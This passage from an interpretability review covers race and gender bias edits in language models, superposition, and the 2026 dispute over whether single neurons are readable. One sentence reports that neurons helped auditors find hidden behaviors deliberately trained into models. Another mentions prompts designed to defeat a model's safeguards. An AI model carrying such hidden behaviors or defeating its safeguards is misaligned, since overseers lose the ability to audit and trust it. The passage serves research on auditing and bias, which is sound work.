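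Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts in realistic tasks. The form of the answer may also matter. A model that invents a patient has to write the patient's race, and turning off a feature for "African-American" makes those words less likely. With the real notes, the model answers "yes" or "no", and the feature can affect that answer only through the rest of the model's computation. Hu and colleagues' intervention also worked on answers that named a race, so its success may not carry over to medical decisions, which they did not test.

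### Removing a direction from every layer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés with different names and pronouns and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview the candidate. The models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

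The researchers removed the bias by editing directions in the activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about White and Black people, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a race direction, u. They found a gender direction in the same way. They then edited the activation vector v at every token and in every layer:

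new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If White candidates average 3 along u and Black candidates average 1, b is 2. The edit sets every candidate's value along u to 2 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Setting the value to zero instead badly damaged some models, probably because zero can be far from any normal value.

Removing the race direction from four open models reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those of Georgetown and Emory. Removing the direction largely closed this gap too, although the direction came from a separate set of artificial texts that did not use colleges as cues. The colleges differ in more than race,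 but the result suggests that names and colleges affect the decision partly through a shared direction, even if different neurons respond to them.

The success may come from editing a direction instead of a few units, from editing every layer, or from both. Ahsan and Wallace turned off their race features in five layers and saw no improvement over turning them off in one. Directions do not always transfer well. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two smaller models and cut bias by about half, but found that the method generalized poorly to differently worded prompts.

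The edit had little effect on general knowledge in two of the models, but it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on a standard test from 73.2% to 69.5%. It also raised that model's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain the whole 13.5-point rise. The gaps between groups were at most 12 points for both race and gender, so raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add no more than about 12 points to the average. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more lenient towards candidates in general.

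## The 2026 dispute over the neuron as a unit

Hu and colleagues changed a model's answers by reversing a few neurons, while Karvonen and Marks removed a bias by editing a direction in every layer. These methods make different assumptions about where a network stores information. By 2023, many researchers had concluded that single neurons were usually unreadable and turned to directions and sparse autoencoder features instead. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this shift had been a mistake, or at least premature.

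### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The main argument against the neuron as a unit comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which showed that superposition can arise during training when features are sparse, meaning each is present in only a few inputs.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but three facts about a text are useful: whether it is in Spanish, whether it is about law, and whether it is about football. The network can give the three features directions 120 degrees apart, which produces these activations:

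| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a Spanish text about neither law nor football, the totals are 1 for Spanish and −0.5 for each of the others, so only Spanish is detected. The other two features work equally well when they occur alone. When two features occur together, the totals are wrong. For a Spanish text about law, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the totals for Spanish and law are both 0.5 instead of 1.

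If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with any of the features have more than one. The network therefore gains a third feature with very little loss. If each were present in half of all texts, 57% of the texts with any feature would have more than one, and the scheme would be nearly useless.

The two neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. Neuron 1 has a negative activation for both law and football, which are unrelated. Removing neuron 2 would leave the Spanish signal intact but make law and football indistinguishable. If real networks work like this, researchers have to recover the three directions before they can study anything, and sparse autoencoders are one way to do that.

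In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Someone who compared only encyclopedia articles in several languages could easily have labelled it a Korean neuron. The researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion sets of the model's activations, and they studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

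Bricken and colleagues also had a person rate neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The researchers found the autoencoder features much easier to interpret, and argue that the typical feature has a clear meaning. But their model had only 512 neurons, so it had far more need to combine unrelated subjects in one neuron than a model with hundreds of thousands. The median score of 0 may therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

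Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues showed with another small example. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though the network has not packed extra features into overlapping directions. When the researchers trained language models to have extremely sparse activations, which rules out superposition, the neurons still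 weren't cleanly interpretable.

Evidence against the neuron as a unit also comes from image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explain AlexNet, an early image network, more completely and more interpretably than neurons do. Parde and colleagues found a similar result in face recognition, where directions, unlike single units, separated identity from gender.

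### How few neurons a model needs

One way to defend neurons is to show that a model needs only a few of them for a given task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with autoencoder features were unfair. Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which, like neuron 221 in BERT, are coordinates of the residual stream and have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the MLP neurons themselves.

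They tested Llama-3.1-8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the researchers measured this preference as the difference between the two logits, m. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to m, kept the top neurons, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Their first score is

faithfulness = (m with only the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all neurons − m with none)

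where "none" means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose m is 5 in the normal model and 1 with every neuron at its average. If the chosen neurons alone give 4.6, their faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9.

The second score, completeness, uses the same formula for the reverse experiment, in which the chosen neurons are held at their averages and the rest work normally. If m falls to 1.2, the score is 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. A score near 0 is good here because it means the remaining neurons don't hold a second copy of the information. Removing neurons one at a time can't rule out a second copy.

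About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. With the same method of estimating contributions, the set had to be about 100 times as large when it was made up of MLP output coordinates. Autoencoder features still had a slight advantage over neurons under this method, but it disappeared when the researchers switched to RelP. RelP replaces each nonlinear step in the network with a linear approximation for the given input, then uses the slope of m to estimate each neuron's contribution.

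The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as being in English. The 100 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb. The number of neurons also doesn't show whether anyone can understand them.

In a separate test, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

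This is some of the best evidence that a single neuron can matter in a large model. But not all the descriptions closely match the neurons' labels. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'". The other 234 neurons also contributed to the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

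Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons in each MLP layer are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

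Average loss, like the average accuracy of image networks, can hide a large effect on a small group. If the removed activations mattered only for one language, which made up 2% of the tokens and started with a typical loss, the loss on that language could rise by 145% while the average rose by 2.9%.

The result also covers only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the rest were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

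Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. The same happened in all four families of dense models.

| Family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
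|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test, which is stricter for larger models because they usually have a lower loss. 2.9% of the loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This difference seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

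Tigges and colleagues did not change the shared expert in the model they tested, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert's neurons, the proportion of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together instead of within each layer reduced the proportion to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to respond to law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

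These results weaken the claim that large models are simple because they are sparse. But 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning, so the results don't show that the neurons are unreadable. The total for a token also covers everything the model does with that token, while Arora and colleagues counted only the neurons that determine which of two verb forms the model produces.

### Whether each neuron has one job

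The claim that attracted the most attention came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, one of the researchers who studied the Trump neuron in CLIP, had helped produce some of that evidence.

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image network, and responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. He had also found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which he now attributes to flaws in the network's design. After he trained the network with later design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy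 to interpret.

He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things as they should have if superposition were the explanation. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several. If language models behave similarly, a small one might have a neuron for Slavic languages where a large one has separate neurons for Russian, Polish and Czech.

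Cammarata's evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles separately makes sense for gated neurons, since a positive activation adds the output vector and a negative one subtracts it. But it also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. For example, the Trump neuron in CLIP responds positively to Donald Trump and negatively to images about Black and gay rights. Counting by pole gives two units with one clear role each, instead of one neuron with two roles or a single complicated one.

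The estimate also depends on which activations the researcher ignores as too weak. The Trump neuron, for example, responds more weakly to images of Trump's associates. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things, and that a single cleanness score should not be taken as precise. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles had no arbitrary mixture of meanings when he counted only strong activations.

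He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. The explanation is plausible, and watching a neuron during training is a good way to test it. But one can find some connection between almost any two subjects after the fact, so a fair test would have to specify in advance what counts as related, or compare the subjects that real neurons combine with random pairs.

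Tigges and colleagues use a stricter definition of a neuron's job. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. They then group the neuron's activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for an overwhelming share of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

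Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked only at what neurons write. They used the J-lens, which turns an internal vector into a list of tokens. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for what later layers do with the vector, using Jacobians averaged over many positions in many texts. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output number changes when an earlier number changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average and can make the lists misleading.

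One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B shows why a neuron's output matters. It makes the same contribution to the output, "John", whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. The texts that trigger it look unrelated, and an automatic description based on them does not mention "John". A researcher who read only the tokens that its output vector promotes would also miss the connection to "John", because the neuron works through negative activations.

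Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrow because it only covers concepts added at the same time. The John neuron passes the test even though it fires in unrelated contexts. A neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative would also pass.

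The result also depends on what counts as one concept. Hu and colleagues associated one neuron in Llama with colonialism, but it also promotes "Colonel". This neuron adds several unrelated concepts if they are counted by meaning, but only one if a shared spelling counts as a concept.

Other researchers were divided about how much had changed. *Media Monitor* describes enthusiastic reactions to Cammarata's essay, including one from a researcher who called it the most important AI paper of the year. It also reports criticism from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and argued that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.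 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts's objection is weaker against the papers published in November, which report experiments. Hilton's objection still applies, because someone who knew the main function of every neuron would still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

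### Whether a description predicts the neuron

If a neuron has a single function, a short description of that function should predict when the neuron fires. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL often failed to do this. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

First, a separate model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. Second, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Third, the agents used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

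The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's test of GPT-4's descriptions. If a neuron fired only for Mexico, the description "Latin America" would still usually pass the test, because random text contains very few passages about Brazil or Peru.

The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Predicted activations can repair the damage from removing a neuron only if they are high on the right tokens and low on the rest. But if a text activates a neuron very strongly, that shows only that the description covers the subject that activates the neuron most, and it may miss other things the neuron responds to.

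The choice of texts could also affect the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most useful in situations that nobody has examined before, so the researchers' collection of documents matters a lot. The post proposes tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to doubt the descriptions but no evidence that they fail. The objection is still worth taking seriously, because neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset until researchers compared the datasets.

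For neurons related to social groups, the most useful additional texts would be ones that standard collections underrepresent, such as text in dialect, conversations that switch between two languages, and writing by group members about themselves. A neuron described as responding to a religion might fire on news reports about it but hardly at all on a believer's diary.

The post also suggests that any explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. A neuron that fires on Spanish text fails this standard if it reveals only that the text is in Spanish. A neuron that predicts whether a model will assume that a Russian-speaking patient is Asian would pass, because the prompt alone does not show what the model will assume.

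In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful as practical tools. They selected neurons using the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. A trained classifier is therefore probably still better at detecting abuse against a particular group when there are enough labelled examples, but neurons could help when there are none.

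### Readable neurons and group information

Much of this dispute is about whether neurons are readable, which is different from whether a few of them hold the information about a group. The French neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments is very readable, but removing it from the largest model raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. A model could have thousands of neurons for French, each with one clear function, without depending on any single one.

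Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Information can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. If group information works the same way, a researcher could list the neurons that contribute to a stereotyped answer and understand most of them, but would have to change many to alter the answer reliably.

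Group information can also be present in neurons that mainly encode something else, as gender was in Parde and colleagues' face recognition network. Suppose 1,000 neurons each clearly detect one topic, such as hospitals, cooking or engineering, but each is also very slightly more active for text about women than for text about men, or the reverse. Together they could identify the gender fairly well, but auditors who examined each neuron separately could correctly conclude that none is a gender neuron and miss the gender information entirely.

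Counting only the strongest activations makes this omission more likely, because the group information in the example consists of small differences at every level of activation. To measure it, a researcher could extend Tigges and colleagues' experiment by training a probe to read gender from the activations, setting the weakest 92.2% to zero, and training a new probe on the rest. If the new probe were much less accurate while the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, the weak activations would be carrying group information that matters little to the model's average predictions.

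Counting a neuron's jobs is especially difficult for languages. Cammarata says that the results depend partly on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and he doesn't think the answer matters much for interpretability. It matters a great deal for research on language neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese shared most of its neurons with other languages, most often Japanese. These shared neurons have more than one job if each language counts separately, but many have only one if "text with Chinese characters" counts as a single job. Neither count is wrong, but a researcher who wants to change a model's Chinese without affecting its Japanese needs to count each language separately.

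The same choice can hide a stereotype. The terrorism neuron in CLIP also responds to "Muslim" and "Islam". Cammarata's scheme would probably count this as one main job with a related offshoot, because the words often appear together in news reports and on the web. But a researcher studying bias is looking for that very relation. A neuron can be clean, in that its meanings are not an arbitrary mixture, and still contain a harmful association. If Cammarata is right that neurons combine things that are related in the training data, we should expect some of those combinations to be stereotypes.

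Arora and colleagues' method could measure how concentrated a stereotype is in a few neurons, which a count of readable neurons can't do. For example, m could be the difference between the logits of "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that". A researcher would keep the top 10, 100, and then 1,000 neurons, and record the faithfulness and completeness of each set across many professions. Voria and colleagues' claim that stereotypes are localized needs this kind of evidence. If 100 neurons accounted for nearly all of the gap, the neuron would be a practical unit for studying and perhaps correcting the stereotype. If it took 50,000, editing a direction would probably be more practical, even if each of them had a clear meaning.
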